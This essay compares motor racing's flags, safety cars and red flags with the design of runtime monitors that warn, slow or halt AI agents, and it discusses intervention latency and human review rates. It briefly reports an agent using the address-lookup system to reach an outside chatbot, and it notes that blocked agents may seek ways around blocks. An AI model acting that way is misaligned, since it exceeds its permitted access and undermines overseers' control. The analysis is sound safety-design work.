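# Graduated Intervention for Fast AI Agents: Lessons from Motor Racing's Flags, Safety Cars and Red Flags

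## Race control, runtime monitors and the time available to intervene

Graduated intervention means supervising a fast and dangerous activity with responses of increasing severity, chosen according to the danger. Motor racing has used it for more than a century. Race officials can warn drivers with flags and lights, slow the whole field, or stop the race. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar problem with agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task by taking a series of actions, such as running commands or using websites. An agent acts faster than a person can review what it does, so software does most of the monitoring, and its designers have to decide in advance when it should warn, slow or stop an agent.

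### Agents and the software that watches them

An agent is a generative model, usually a language model, running in a loop. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, describes a cycle in which the system observes its surroundings, forms a plan, calls a tool, records the result and starts again. A tool call is a single action the agent takes outside its own text. It names a tool and gives the details the tool needs, for instance an email program with an address and a message. Text that stays inside the loop does little by itself, but once a tool has run, it may already have deleted a file or sent a message to a stranger.

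A runtime monitor is software that watches an agent while it works and can intervene before the task ends. The strictest kind sits between the agent and its tools. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that suspends each tool call before it runs and works out what the call would change. If the result would break a rule, the monitor blocks the call and sends the agent an explanation so that it can try another way. Otherwise the tool runs. Looser monitors read the record of a session afterwards and pass anything suspicious to a person.

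*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that neither checking an agent's finished work nor testing it thoroughly beforehand is enough. Reviewers miss some of the errors in AI systems' outputs, and nobody can list every possible sequence of actions in advance, because developers build agents to be flexible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve each action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is.

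*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates that staff at the leading AI companies review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity. At Anthropic, monitors mark roughly 100,000 session transcripts a week as suspicious. Other software filters and summarises these, and people read about 50, or one in 2,000. The figures are based on voluntary disclosures, and Anthropic's cover only its most-used internal platform, but even if they were wrong by a factor of ten, people would still be reviewing very little of what agents do.

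### Race control

No single official can see a whole racing circuit, so the Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), the governing body of world motor sport, recommends spreading observers around the track. Under the FIA's *Appendix H 2026* (2026), which covers track supervision and emergency services, officials keep a race safe by observing, signalling and intervening. Marshals do much of this work from trackside marshal posts, where they watch one stretch of track and signal to drivers. Together, the posts should have a view of all the road between the barriers. Neighbouring posts should be able to see one another and be no more than 500 m apart. Each post should have a two-way link to race control and an independent backup. Marshals warn drivers of dangers the drivers may be unable to foresee, report incidents at once and go onto the track when necessary.

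Race control is the room of officials who supervise the race and decide when to slow or stop it. At the 2024 Miami Grand Prix, a Motorsport.com reporter saw over 30 people working there at three rows of desks, facing a video wall that showed footage from at least 25 track cameras (*What goes on inside Formula 1's race control room*). Sensors in the cars automatically detect hard impacts and trigger an alert on a medical analyst's screen, showing how severe the impact was and where it happened.

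The FIA's *Appendix V 2026* (2026) gives a championship's race director "overriding authority" over practice and the race. The clerk of the course is responsible for what physically happens at the track, but can give the relevant orders only with the race director's express agreement. According to Autosport, a motor racing magazine, the race director decides whether to stop a session or send out the safety car, and the clerk of the course relays the decision to the marshal posts. Such an order passes through several people before a driver sees it, and each adds delay. Marshals can operate most signal lights themselves, so warnings of local dangers pass through fewer people, but only race control should operate the red lights.

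### Warning, slowdown, halt and release

Interventions in both settings fall into three levels. A warning alerts the driver or agent to danger and leaves the response to them. A slowdown enforces a limit on speed, or on the actions an agent may take, while the activity continues. A halt is an order or mechanism that stops the activity.

Release is the step that lifts a warning, slowdown or halt and lets normal operation resume. After a halt on a circuit, the cars wait behind a painted line until officials tell the drivers whether the race will go on. For agents, Raftari proposes that testing restart after a security incident only once new controls address the cause and a supervised attack has confirmed that the repaired boundary holds. If a halt is hard to lift, a supervisor will probably be more hesitant to order one.

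Some interventions only inform, while others enforce. A flag cannot brake a car, so even the order to stop a race depends on each driver obeying it. Agent monitors can be of either kind. *AgentTether* (2026) describes software that adds a correction to the result of a tool call and then lets the agent continue. The checker in *Outcome Monitors* (2026) also gives the agent a nonbinding signal after a call. The same paper contrasts this with a gate, which enforces certain checks by blocking any call that fails them.

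Even a nonbinding signal can do damage if it is a false alarm, meaning an intervention against harmless behaviour. *Outcome Monitors* warns that a mistaken signal may lead the agent into a harmful action it would not otherwise have taken. Designers can also mix the two kinds. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) sketches a monitor that estimates the risk of each call and then allows it, sends it for review, confines it to an isolated environment or blocks it.

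As *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) points out, a monitor can prevent an operation only if it sits at a boundary where the operation can be held. If an agent delegates part of its task to another agent on a remote system, the first agent's system may receive regular updates but have no way to stop the work.

### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, make a related distinction between oversight and control, which people writing about AI often use interchangeably. They follow research on company boards in defining control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". In the same research, oversight means monitoring what others do without acting directly.

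Their scheme also separates control from oversight by timing. Control happens before or during operation, while oversight happens afterwards or belongs to policy and governance. Live monitoring fits this scheme awkwardly because it happens during operation, but they class it as active oversight. They accept that oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to some form of control. For example, an anomaly detector that alerts a person can prevent harm only if that person has a way to intervene.

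During a race or an agent's run, a supervisor's ability to act matters more than the timing of the label. A marshal with a radio but no flags would have oversight of a stretch of track. Flags add control, to the extent that drivers obey them. Similarly, an AI company has only oversight if its monitor scans transcripts and alerts staff who cannot pause the agent.

### The timing condition

Control also has to take effect in time. Somebody or something must detect the danger, decide what to do and send the signal, and the driver or agent must respond, all before the harm occurs:

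> detection time + decision time + signalling time + response time < time to harm

Manheim and Homewood call a failure to meet this condition a speed mismatch, and add that a person in the chain needs time to understand the situation as well as to react. Raftari calls the problem "intervention latency" and proposes a test that compares the shortest time in which an agent has reached a harmful effect with the time the alert and the stop take under a realistic workload, with several agents running at once. The shortest time is the right one to use because a supervisor fast enough for the average case will still be too slow to stop the fastest ones.

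A car at 300 km/h covers 83.3 m every second, so it travels the 500 m between two marshal posts in 6 seconds. Suppose one car spins and stops just beyond a post as another passes the previous post at that speed. The FIA asks for signal lights that drivers cannot miss from 250 m away in bright sunshine, a distance the approaching car covers in 3 seconds. The marshals therefore have about 3 seconds to notice the spin and switch on the light, and the driver has the other 3 to see it, react and brake. The marshals don't have time to consult race control first. A slow lamp would also use up some of the available time, and the FIA's specification calls for lights that reach full brightness with little or no delay.

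The same calculation applies to an agent, with tool calls in place of metres. If an agent makes a tool call every 5 seconds and a person takes two minutes to review one, the agent makes 24 more calls before the reviewer can decide whether the first was harmful. Reviewing those 24 calls at the same pace would take 48 minutes, and the agent would make another 576 in that time.

Two minutes is optimistic. Pistillo and colleagues split the response time into three lags: from the agent's action to the monitor's alert, from the alert to human review, and from review to a remedy. They illustrate these with an incident OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent used the internet's address-lookup system to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it 3 minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. At one call every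 5 seconds, an agent could make 1,800 calls in 2.5 hours. One disclosed case cannot establish what is typical, but here most of the delay came after human review began, and a faster monitor would have saved at most 15 minutes.

The wait grows when many alerts arrive at once. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 alerts at a company whose staff review about 50 transcripts a week. At that rate, clearing the queue would take 100 weeks. Reviewers would presumably work faster in an emergency, though nobody knows by how much.

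If a monitor suspends a call, the call cannot do harm while it waits. Race control has no equivalent, since nobody can freeze a moving car. But suspending calls slows the agent down. If a person spent two minutes on every call, each step would take 125 seconds instead of 5, making the agent 25 times slower. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic estimate that Claude sessions already spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Holding every call for a person would remove most of the reason for using an agent, so a monitor has to let most calls through and hold only selected ones.

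Pausing individual calls also misses some dangers. OpenAI observes that many safety controls block an individual action or ask the user to approve it, whereas long-running models may act for hours, days or weeks. Checking each action separately then doesn't show where the whole sequence is heading. An agent that is blocked can also keep looking for a way around the block. A late halt may leave the damage in place, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cautions that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not be effective for agents, particularly where their actions are irreversible.

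A supervisor therefore has to decide which signs should move a monitor from a warning to a slowdown, or straight to a halt. Halting an agent at every doubt would waste most of its work, while answering every danger with a warning would rely too heavily on the agent to comply. The rules may also come too late if people write them only after an accident has exposed a gap, because the first serious accident with this technology could be very large.

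Racing can inform both questions, although a driver who ignores a signal risks death and an agent does not. Race officials supervise fast participants from a distance, with partial information and little time, and the watching crowd gives them a reason to avoid needless stoppages. They have tried warnings, slowdowns and halts under these conditions. The rules are public, with known dates, and fatal crashes shaped many of them, so readers can compare what the rules allowed officials to do before and after an accident.

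## Racing flags: what each signal orders and who may give it

Racing flags took decades to acquire fixed meanings. At the first Indianapolis 500, in 1911, officials started the race with a red flag, which meant the course was clear. Doctor Indy's *History of Indy 500 Flags* (2025) lists the other colours of the time: yellow meant stop at once because the course was blocked, blue meant a crash, and green marked a driver's final lap. In 1922 the organisers changed yellow to mean slow down, hold position and watch for danger. In 1930 they revised the whole set to match road and railway signals more closely. Green now started the race, yellow covered every kind of incident and red meant stop. By 1937 the flags were nearly the same as today's.

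Other tracks also used red to start races. According to Motor Sport's *Chequered Flag* (2014), the starter A. V. Ebblewhite used a red flag at Brooklands in England for some years before changing to a Union flag. A contributor to Flags of the World, a hobbyists' site, dates the first racing flags to 1899 and gives red as the signal to stop. If that is right, red first meant stop, then start at some tracks, then stop again. Only the chequered flag has kept its original meaning, according to RACER's *A colorful MSHFA exhibit chronicles the ever-evolving history of racing flags* (2022).

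Some flags still have different meanings under different rules. A white flag marks the last lap at Indianapolis, but under FIA rules it warns of a much slower vehicle ahead. National bodies tend to follow the FIA, and most of the definitions in Motorsport Australia's *Track Control and Flag Signalling* (2025) match the FIA's almost word for word.

### From yellow to red

The FIA defines its signals in Appendix H, whose current edition dates from June 2026. These are the main signals to all drivers, in order of severity:

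| Signal | What drivers must do | Where it applies | How officials lift it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single waved yellow | Slow down, do not overtake, prepare to change direction | From the flag to the green flag after the incident | Green flag at the post after the incident | Marshals at the post |
| Double waved yellow | Slow down significantly, do not overtake, prepare to change direction or stop | From the flag to the green flag after the incident | Green flag at the post after the incident | Marshals at the post |
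| Double yellow with SLOW board | Keep to a speed limit | One section of track | Green flag at the next post | Clerk of the course or race director |
| Code 60 (purple flag, "60" in a white circle) | Keep to 60 km/h, do not overtake | Whole circuit | Waved green flags at all posts at once | Race director or clerk of the course |
| Single yellow with FCY board (full course yellow) | Keep to a single speed limit | Whole circuit | Green flags at the posts | Clerk of the course or race director |
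| Red | Slow down at once, do not overtake, drive slowly to the pits (practice) or the red flag line (race) | Whole circuit | Officials announce whether the race will resume | Clerk of the course, under the race director |

Drivers must slow down for a yellow flag, but it counts as a warning because each driver chooses how much to slow. A SLOW board, Code 60 or full course yellow counts as a slowdown because officials set the speed.

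Marshals wave one yellow flag for a hazard beside the track or partly on it. They wave two if the hazard blocks some or all of the track, or if marshals are working on or beside the track. They normally show yellow only at the post just before the hazard, so drivers elsewhere can keep racing. The clerk of the course can order yellow flags at earlier posts to give drivers more time to react. A circuit can paint a line 10 cm wide at the track's edge, or stand a flexible marker there, to settle arguments over where the overtaking ban begins.

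A speed limit that covers only one sector suits a long circuit. 24 Hours of Le Mans' *Flags, safety procedures and penalties explained* describes *slow zones* with a limit of 80 km/h, where drivers must stay two car lengths behind the car in front. If a car normally averages 240 km/h through a 1 km zone, the limit adds 30 seconds to its lap. The same limit over the whole 13.6 km circuit would lengthen a lap from about three and a half minutes to more than ten.

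Code 60 and full course yellow both limit every car to the same speed. The limit under Code 60 is 60 km/h. Other full course limits vary by series, and Le Mans uses 80 km/h. Under a related procedure, the virtual safety car, the limit need not be fixed. In all of these procedures, marshals still wave double yellow flags on the approach to the incident if the danger there requires them.

Marshals wave the Code 60 flag for at least one lap and until every car has visibly slowed, and then hold it still. To end the restriction, marshals at all posts wave green flags at the same moment. If they did so one after another, some drivers would be back at racing speed while others were still doing 60.

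A halt takes the most work to lift. If officials have opened the track to service vehicles during the halt, they must close it again before racing resumes. A course car showing a red flag or light makes an inspection lap, and the clerk of the course checks that the road is clear, staff are in position and every entrance to the track is shut.

Marshals warn of oil or water on the track by holding a yellow flag with red stripes still. They show it for at least four laps, unless the surface recovers sooner, and this warning needs no green flag. By then every driver has presumably felt the slippery patch.

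### Who may give each signal

Every marshal post has two yellow flags and a red one. Marshals may wave a yellow without instruction, but they may wave the red only when the clerk of the course tells them to. In Autosport's *Qatar F1 Q3 yellow flags were justified, says Masi*, Michael Masi, then Formula 1's race director, explained that trackside officials decide for themselves whether a danger needs one yellow or two. Only race control can turn on the red lights or deploy the safety car and the virtual safety car.

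Near the end of qualifying for the 2021 Qatar Grand Prix, Pierre Gasly damaged his car and stopped on the pit straight, where marshals waved first one yellow flag and then two. Max Verstappen and Valtteri Bottas received grid penalties for failing to respect the flags. Verstappen's team boss, Christian Horner, blamed a "rogue marshal", and the FIA warned him for it. Masi defended the marshals, saying they had "acted upon instinct of what was before them".

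The FIA's division of authority makes sense given the time available and the harm a mistake could do. Marshals may not have time to consult race control before warning a driver, and if the warning is false, drivers lose some time at one corner. A mistaken red flag stops everyone and can change the result, so it's worth having someone with a view of the whole circuit confirm the need. It is hard to show whether this arrangement has prevented many mistaken stoppages, because there is little record of red flags that were never waved.

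The FIA also guards against unintended signals. Marshals should not wear yellow or red, circuits should not place red and yellow lights side by side, and the design of local control boxes should prevent accidental operation. Motorsport Australia divides control of the lights more strictly than the FIA does. Only race control operates the red and safety car panels, and only trackside marshals operate the others.

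Under central control, a halt may come late. In qualifying for the 2024 São Paulo Grand Prix, Lance Stroll crashed in the rain and race control took 40 seconds to show a red flag. Verstappen had lost his lap because of the double yellow flags, and he fell to 12th as other drivers improved their times. His team argued that an immediate halt would have left him time for another attempt. RACER's *Verstappen fumes at race control ahead of P17 race start* (2024) reported that the session had continued so that drivers ahead of the crash could finish their laps.

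Autosport's *The Brazilian GP red flag delay that Red Bull claims cost Verstappen* gives a different reason. Race control could see from Stroll's onboard camera that he was still trying to drive back to the pits, where his team could begin repairs before the race later that day. Officials stopped the session once he clearly could not. They had been content to wait because the double yellows already acted as a local red flag, requiring drivers to slow down and be ready to stop. When Fernando Alonso and Alex Albon crashed more heavily later in the session, officials showed the red flag quickly.

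The local warning therefore gave race control time to decide, and the disputed loss was a place on the grid. The consequences of not stopping were far graver at the 1973 Dutch Grand Prix, where Roger Williamson's car crashed on lap 8, overturned and caught fire. According to the race report *Dutch GP 1973*, fellow driver David Purley stopped and tried to rescue him without help from the ill-equipped marshals, and officials did not stop the race. Williamson died. Herman Brammer, a marshal at a nearby post, recalls in F1 Forgotten Drivers' *Interview with Herman Brammer* that he could only wave the yellow flag. There were fire extinguishers, but he and his colleagues were not allowed to use them.

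Yellow flags could protect drivers approaching the wreck but could not help the man inside it. Under the current Appendix H, at least two marshals with extinguishers should go to an accident immediately. They still need race control's permission to enter the circuit, so a failed radio could delay both a rescue and a red flag, which is one reason the independent back-up link at each post matters. At any post with more than two people, one person able to speak to race control must stay there throughout. Signal lights should have an uninterruptible power supply and a repeater that alerts the next post when they come on.

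### Flags for a single car

Yellow and red flags apply to every driver who reaches them, whoever caused the danger. Three other flags are for one driver. Officials hold them still, usually at the start line, with the car's number on a board:

- **Black and white, divided diagonally:** a warning for unsporting behaviour, or for an action that may bring a penalty if the driver repeats it. Officials show it only once.
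- **Black with an orange disc:** the car has a mechanical fault that could endanger its driver or others. The driver must stop at the pits on the next lap and may rejoin once the chief scrutineer, who inspects the cars, accepts the repair.
- **Black:** the driver must stop at the pits, or another place named in the rules, on the next approach to the pit entry. If the driver does not comply, officials should show it for no more than four laps in a row.

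These flags take effect slowly. If a fault develops just after a car passes the start line, its driver may cover almost a full lap before seeing the flag and then most of another before reaching the pits. Officials also immediately inform the team, which can relay the message to the driver. Even so, the flags suit dangers that can wait a minute or two, and marshals may still need yellow flags to protect other cars in the meantime.

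Different officials also decide when to use them. A marshal can slow every car at a corner but cannot order any car off the track. Only the stewards, who judge breaches of the rules, may decide on a black flag. The clerk of the course normally decides on the other two. An order to one driver can end that driver's race, whereas a yellow flag slows rivals as well and implies no fault.

Showing the black and white flag only once probably helps keep drivers taking it seriously. A driver who saw the same warning every lap, with no consequence, would soon learn to ignore it.

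If a driver ignores a black flag at Indianapolis, officials can show a black flag with a white cross, which means they have stopped scoring the car, as Doctor Indy explains. In Formula 1, the FIA's *2026 Formula 1 Penalty Guidelines* recommend disqualification and five penalty points for ignoring a black flag in a race. Twelve points trigger a race ban.

### Getting drivers to comply

Because flags only inform drivers, officials need a way to check compliance, and drivers need a reason to comply. It must be evident that a driver shown a yellow flag braked earlier or noticeably slowed down. For years, this rule left room for argument about how much was enough. The Race's *F1 changes penalty and racing rules for 2026* (2026) reports that the FIA added guidance on yellow flags this season after calls for clarity.

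The FIA's *Driving Standards Guidelines* (2026) put the burden of proof on the driver. One way to meet it is to take at least 5% longer through the sector than on an earlier lap in similar conditions, or 15% longer under double yellows. Stewards also examine how the driver used the throttle, brakes and steering. The guidelines inform the stewards' decisions but do not bind the stewards, since the FIA describes the guidelines as having "no regulatory value".

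The 15% test is fairly lenient. A driver who normally averages 200 km/h through a sector could meet it by averaging 174 km/h. The average does not show how fast the car was going at the hazard, and stewards can expect drivers to slow more in poor visibility. Still, a driver doing 174 km/h has little chance of stopping for a marshal in the road. Under a fixed limit such as 60 km/h, the driver no longer decides how much to slow down.

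A fixed limit is dangerous if only some drivers obey it, because a car at racing speed may come up behind one doing 60. The FIA recommends Code 60 only where officials can monitor speeds or the gaps between cars live. Indianapolis used an earlier system of this kind from 1972 to 1978. Doctor Indy recounts that electronic boards showed drivers their interval to the car ahead, which they had to keep constant under yellow. Drivers found ways to cheat, and in 1979 the organisers began using a pace car to gather the field instead.

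Penalties rise with the severity of the signal. The FIA guidelines recommend a drop of five grid places for failing to slow under a single yellow in qualifying, and ten under a double yellow or red. In a race, they recommend a 10-second penalty or a drive through the pit lane for a single yellow, a 10-second stop in the pits for a double yellow, and either that stop or a black flag for a red flag.

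Officials can also remove the reward for disobeying. In practice and qualifying, drivers must abandon a lap on which they meet double yellows. Stewards used to judge whether a driver had slowed enough. Formula 1's *Drivers to have lap times set under double waved yellows deleted* explains that from the 2021 United States Grand Prix, officials deleted these lap times automatically. The driver Yuki Tsunoda told Autosport that this would let everyone slow down, since the lap was lost anyway. The disputed penalties in Qatar came a month later, so removing the reward did not always make drivers comply.

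The FIA also reminds drivers that "speeding is pointless" under a red flag, since officials close the pit exit and take the race result, or the restart order, from a point before the flag came out. Under a single yellow in a race, by contrast, the lap still counts, and a driver who slows more than a rival loses ground.

The rules still left unclear whether a lap counted if it ended just after a red flag. In qualifying at Imola in 2025, Oliver Bearman appeared to have set a time good enough to reach the next round, but officials deleted it. Onboard footage suggested that he noticed the red flag only after crossing the line, although the first signal had appeared three seconds earlier. The dispute delayed qualifying by 25 minutes, according to F1i's *FIA confirms new 2026 rule*. Under the 2026 rules, any lap completed after a red flag is first shown is invalid. The official timing system normally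 determines when the flag was first shown, so stewards no longer have to decide what the driver saw.

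## The safety car: slowing the whole field, and its side effects

A safety car, known in American racing as a pace car, is a fast road car driven by a professional. Competitors follow it until race control lets them race again. Like a speed limit, it slows every car, but it also gathers them into a queue instead of leaving them spread around the circuit.

The queue gives marshals time to work. If 22 cars, each 5 m long, follow one another at the largest gap Formula 1 normally allows, ten car lengths, the queue is about 1.2 km long. On a 5 km circuit at 100 km/h, it passes a wreck in 42 seconds, and the marshals then have more than two minutes before it comes back. If the cars were spread evenly around the circuit at the same speed, one would pass every 8 seconds.

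### How a safety car period runs

Under the FIA's *2026 Formula 1* (2026), the championship's current sporting rules, the race director may send out the safety car only when a competitor or official on or beside the track faces immediate physical danger that does not call for a halt. For lesser dangers there is the virtual safety car, which slows the field without putting a car on the track. A full safety car period runs as follows:

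1. The race director orders the car out. Race control messages every team, light panels show "SC", and marshals at every post wave yellow flags and hold up SC boards. The safety car joins the track with its orange lights on, wherever the leader happens to be.
2. Drivers slow down and stop overtaking. While they catch up with the queue, they must take at least a minimum time through each sector, so nobody can race round to join it.
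3. The queue forms. If the safety car has come out ahead of the wrong competitor, a green light on its roof tells the cars between it and the leader to pass. In poor visibility the race director can raise the maximum gap to 20 car lengths, a power that PlanetF1's *Practice session changes and wet-weather controls revealed in new FIA documents* lists among the changes for 2026.
4. Marshals clear the track. Drivers may enter the pits only to change tyres, and every lap counts towards the race distance.
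5. If it is safe, the race director tells lapped cars, which are at least a full lap behind the leader, to overtake the leaders and the safety car and drive round to the back of the queue. This removes slower cars from between drivers who are fighting for position. The safety car comes in at the end of the following lap unless the track still needs it.
6. Race control announces that the safety car is coming in, and it switches off its orange lights. The leader now sets the pace. Drivers must not brake or accelerate erratically, and they may not overtake until they cross the start line.

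Drivers need notice of the release. Under Motorsport UK's *Action Sheet Safety Car* (2026), the safety car in British national racing should run with its lights off for at least a quarter of a lap on circuits longer than two miles and half a lap on shorter ones. The minimum is therefore about three quarters of a mile on both a three-mile circuit and a 1.5-mile one.

A red flag is safer than a safety car for anyone working on the track, since no racing cars pass, but it takes much longer to lift. Officials must give teams at least ten minutes' notice before racing resumes, and the field must still follow the safety car before a standing or rolling start. Cars queuing behind a safety car also keep some heat in their tyres and air flowing through their radiators.

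Stopping the race also affects the competition. Teams may change tyres and repair accident damage during the stoppage, so a driver who has already made a pit stop for tyres loses an advantage to rivals who can now change theirs without losing time. Using the safety car instead avoids these effects, but laps still count while marshals work, and after a late accident the race can end before the track is clear.

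### Canada 1973: the wrong car

Roger Williamson's death at Zandvoort in July 1973 persuaded Grand Prix officials to borrow the pace car from American oval racing. According to 8W's *Probably the craziest race of the 20th century*, they tried one twice in practice in Austria three weeks later and first used one in a race that September, at Mosport Park in Canada. The new rule, described in Motor Sport's *1973 Canadian Grand Prix race report* (1973), required the pace car to go out in front of the leader whenever a rescue vehicle was on the track.

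Nobody was sure who was leading by the time officials needed the pace car, because the track had dried after heavy rain, almost everyone had stopped for new tyres, and officials were recording each lap by hand. When François Cevert and Jody Scheckter collided, race control decided that the leader was Howden Ganley, who was well down the order. Peter Macintosh, the passenger in the pace car, queried this by radio three times, and each time officials told him to stay ahead of Ganley's car, number 25. In *How McLAREN stole my only GP 'win’*, Ganley remembers trying to get past and Macintosh waving him back.

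The cars just ahead of Ganley carried on at racing speed, drove round the circuit and joined the back of the queue, which gained them almost a full lap. Peter Revson was one of them, while Emerson Fittipaldi was just behind Ganley and had to slow down. Revson beat Fittipaldi by 33 seconds, and a lap took about 75, so the gain was probably larger than the winning margin. Motor Sport concluded that Fittipaldi lost the race because of the pace car. That is plausible, although the rest of the race might have gone differently if he had restarted nearer the front.

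Officials needed three hours to confirm the result, according to Motor Sport, or five, according to 8W. Ganley, who officially finished sixth, never accepted it. He and his partner spent days going through the charts and concluded that he must have finished first or third.

Electronic timing has made this mistake much less likely, and the green light gives officials a way to correct it. But a safety car changes who has the advantage even when it picks up the right car. A leader who has built up a 20-second gap may restart with a rival 50 m behind, which is less than a second at racing speed. Drivers also lose less ground by changing tyres. A stop takes about as long as usual, since the pit lane has its own speed limit, but rivals on the track are moving much more slowly. Drivers who have just passed the pit entry when the safety car comes out must wait another lap to get the same benefit.

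Officials can argue that protecting people on the track justifies this, and every driver runs the same risk of losing out. But a slowdown imposed on everyone still affects drivers differently depending on where they were when it began.

### Imola 1994: a slow car and cold tyres

Formula 1 wrote the safety car into its rules in 1993. The following year, at the San Marino Grand Prix at Imola, a collision on the starting grid brought out the safety car, an Opel Vectra modified from a family saloon. It was too slow, and its brakes faded on the first lap, so its driver had to go slower still. Ayrton Senna, who was leading, pulled alongside to urge him to go faster. Racing resumed on lap 6. On lap 7 Senna's car ran off the road at Tamburello, a very fast left-hand bend, and hit a concrete wall. He died later that day.

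One theory connects the two events through tyre pressure. Racing tyres lose heat at low speed, and the air inside them loses pressure as it cools. If it cooled from 100°C to 60°C at constant volume, its absolute pressure would fall by about 11%. A softer tyre has a slightly smaller radius, which lowers the car. Cars of that period already ran very close to the road, and Tamburello was bumpy. If the underside struck the ground, the impact could take weight off the tyres and disturb the airflow that pressed the car onto the track, so the driver could lose grip in the middle of the bend.

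The safety car was slow, and low speeds cool tyres, but it has not been established that cold tyres caused the crash. Senna's lap 6 was one of the fastest of the race, which is hard to reconcile with tyres that were still very cold, although a tyre can have good grip before it regains its full pressure.

Investigators found the steering column broken, which suggests a rival explanation. Senna's team, Williams, had modified the column to give him more room, and Italy's highest court eventually attributed the crash to its failure. Adrian Newey, who designed the car, has accepted that the column was badly made but argues that the rear of the car slid first, which a steering failure would not explain. He has suggested that debris may have punctured a tyre. The safety car could have contributed to Senna's death, but nobody has shown that it did.

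Formula 1 has used much faster safety cars since 1996, mostly from Mercedes-Benz, which reduces the cooling without removing it.

The restart is a better documented hazard. The leader may keep the pace slow until close to the line, and drivers far back in the queue cannot see when the front cars accelerate. At the 2020 Tuscan Grand Prix, some drivers towards the back sped up before the cars ahead did. The collision that followed on the main straight put four cars out of the race, and officials had to show a red flag. Bunching the cars had protected marshals from passing traffic, but it also left the cars so close together at the restart that one driver's mistake could affect many others.

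Pausing an agent may have a side effect similar to tyres cooling behind a safety car. If a monitor holds an agent for an hour while other people and programs keep changing the files it was working on, the agent will resume with an out-of-date picture of its task.

### Singapore 2008: a crash on purpose

In 2007 and 2008, officials closed the pit lane as soon as they deployed the safety car, and opened it only when the cars had lined up and passed the pit entry. This removed the temptation to race past an accident to reach the pits. It also made a stop just before a safety car period very valuable, because rivals who still needed fuel had to wait or take a penalty.

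Renault exploited this at the 2008 Singapore Grand Prix. Fernando Alonso started 15th and made an unusually early pit stop. Shortly afterwards his teammate, Nelson Piquet Jr, drove into a wall at a corner with no crane nearby, so officials could not remove the car quickly and sent out the safety car. Alonso moved up as the drivers ahead made their stops, and he won.

In 2009, after Renault had dropped him, Piquet admitted to the FIA that he had crashed on purpose, though the crash had looked like an ordinary mistake. The FIA gave the team a suspended disqualification and banned its principal, Flavio Briatore, and its engineering chief, Pat Symonds, but a French court later overturned both bans. The FIA found no evidence that Alonso had known of the plan.

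Race control's decision was reasonable, because a wrecked car endangers people whether or not its driver meant to crash, and officials had no time to investigate his motives. Better judgement would therefore not have prevented the fraud. Punishment may deter other teams, but only if someone discovers the fraud, and in this case that took a confession from a driver with a grievance.

Officials can also reduce the reward for exploiting a safety car. For 2009, before the plot became public, the FIA replaced the pit lane closure with a minimum time for reaching the pits. This removed the incentive to speed while keeping the pits open to everyone. However, a tyre stop still loses less time under a safety car than at racing speed, so a team can gain from a well-timed accident.

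A monitor that slowed every agent in a company whenever one misbehaved would have the same weakness. An attacker could disrupt the company's work by corrupting just one agent, because the monitor would then slow them all.

### Belgium and Abu Dhabi 2021: when to let go

At the 2021 Belgian Grand Prix, it rained so hard that officials never let the cars race. After a long delay, the cars followed the safety car for a few laps before a red flag. Laps behind the safety car count, so there was an official result, taken from the end of lap 1. Max Verstappen won, and the top ten received half points. The FIA has since required at least two laps without a safety car before it awards points.

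That December, Verstappen and Lewis Hamilton arrived in Abu Dhabi level on points for the last race of the season. Hamilton was well ahead when Nicholas Latifi crashed on lap 53 of 58. According to *The FIA report on the 2021 F1 Abu Dhabi Grand Prix* (2022), marshals waved double yellow flags at once, and race control deployed the safety car 17 seconds after the crash. Verstappen stopped for new soft tyres. Hamilton stayed out on old hard ones and kept the lead, with five lapped cars between him and Verstappen in the queue.

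Clearing the wreck took longer than expected, partly because Latifi's brakes had caught fire. On lap 56, with debris still on the track, race control announced that lapped cars would not be allowed to overtake. Verstappen's team boss, Christian Horner, radioed the race director, Michael Masi, to ask why, and told him, "You only need one racing lap." Three minutes after the announcement, on lap 57, the track was clear and race control told the five lapped cars between Hamilton and Verstappen to pass. Three other lapped cars stayed where they were. Masi then called the safety car in at the end of that lap. Verstappen overtook Hamilton on the final lap and won the championship.

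Two parts of Article 48.12 of the 2021 rules were at issue. It required "any" lapped cars to pass, and once the last of them had passed the leader, the safety car was to come in at the end of the following lap. Under the next article, the safety car would come in at the end of the lap in which race control announced its return.

Skipping the extra lap mattered more than leaving three lapped cars in place, because those three were behind Verstappen and could not affect the fight for the lead. If lapped cars passed on lap 57, the following lap was the last of the race. Had Masi waited for it, the race would have finished behind the safety car with Hamilton in front. He could also have restarted with all the lapped cars in place, which would have given Verstappen one lap to pass five cars and then Hamilton. A red flag soon after the crash would have allowed both men to fit new tyres. Each option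 favoured one of the two drivers to some degree, and by then everyone could see which driver it would favour.

Hamilton's team, Mercedes, protested. Autosport's *Full FIA stewards’ verdict on Mercedes protest over Abu Dhabi GP race* records Red Bull's defence that "any" does not mean "all", and that another rule gave the race director overriding authority over the safety car. Masi told the stewards that the procedure was meant to remove cars that would interfere with racing between the leaders, and that the teams had long wanted races to end under green flags where possible. The stewards accepted that he might not have applied Article 48.12 fully, but ruled that the announcement overrode it. They also declined to take the result from an earlier lap, because that would have shortened the race retrospectively. Mercedes gave notice of an appeal and then withdrew it.

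The FIA's own inquiry was more critical of the procedure. The FIA (2022) said that Masi had called the safety car in without the additional lap the rules required. It found that he had acted in good faith, under severe time pressure and pressure from the teams, and that the two articles were open to different interpretations. It also found that some lapped cars were not let through because of human error in identifying them manually.

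That last explanation is hard to reconcile with what Masi told the stewards on the night. The five cars were exactly the ones separating the two title contenders, which fits a deliberate choice better than a mistake in compiling a list. In *Our verdict on the FIA's Abu Dhabi 2021 report*, Mitchell complained instead that the FIA still had not explained why anyone considered the early recall legitimate. He thought the recall had decided the race.

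The FIA changed both the rules and the way it runs races:

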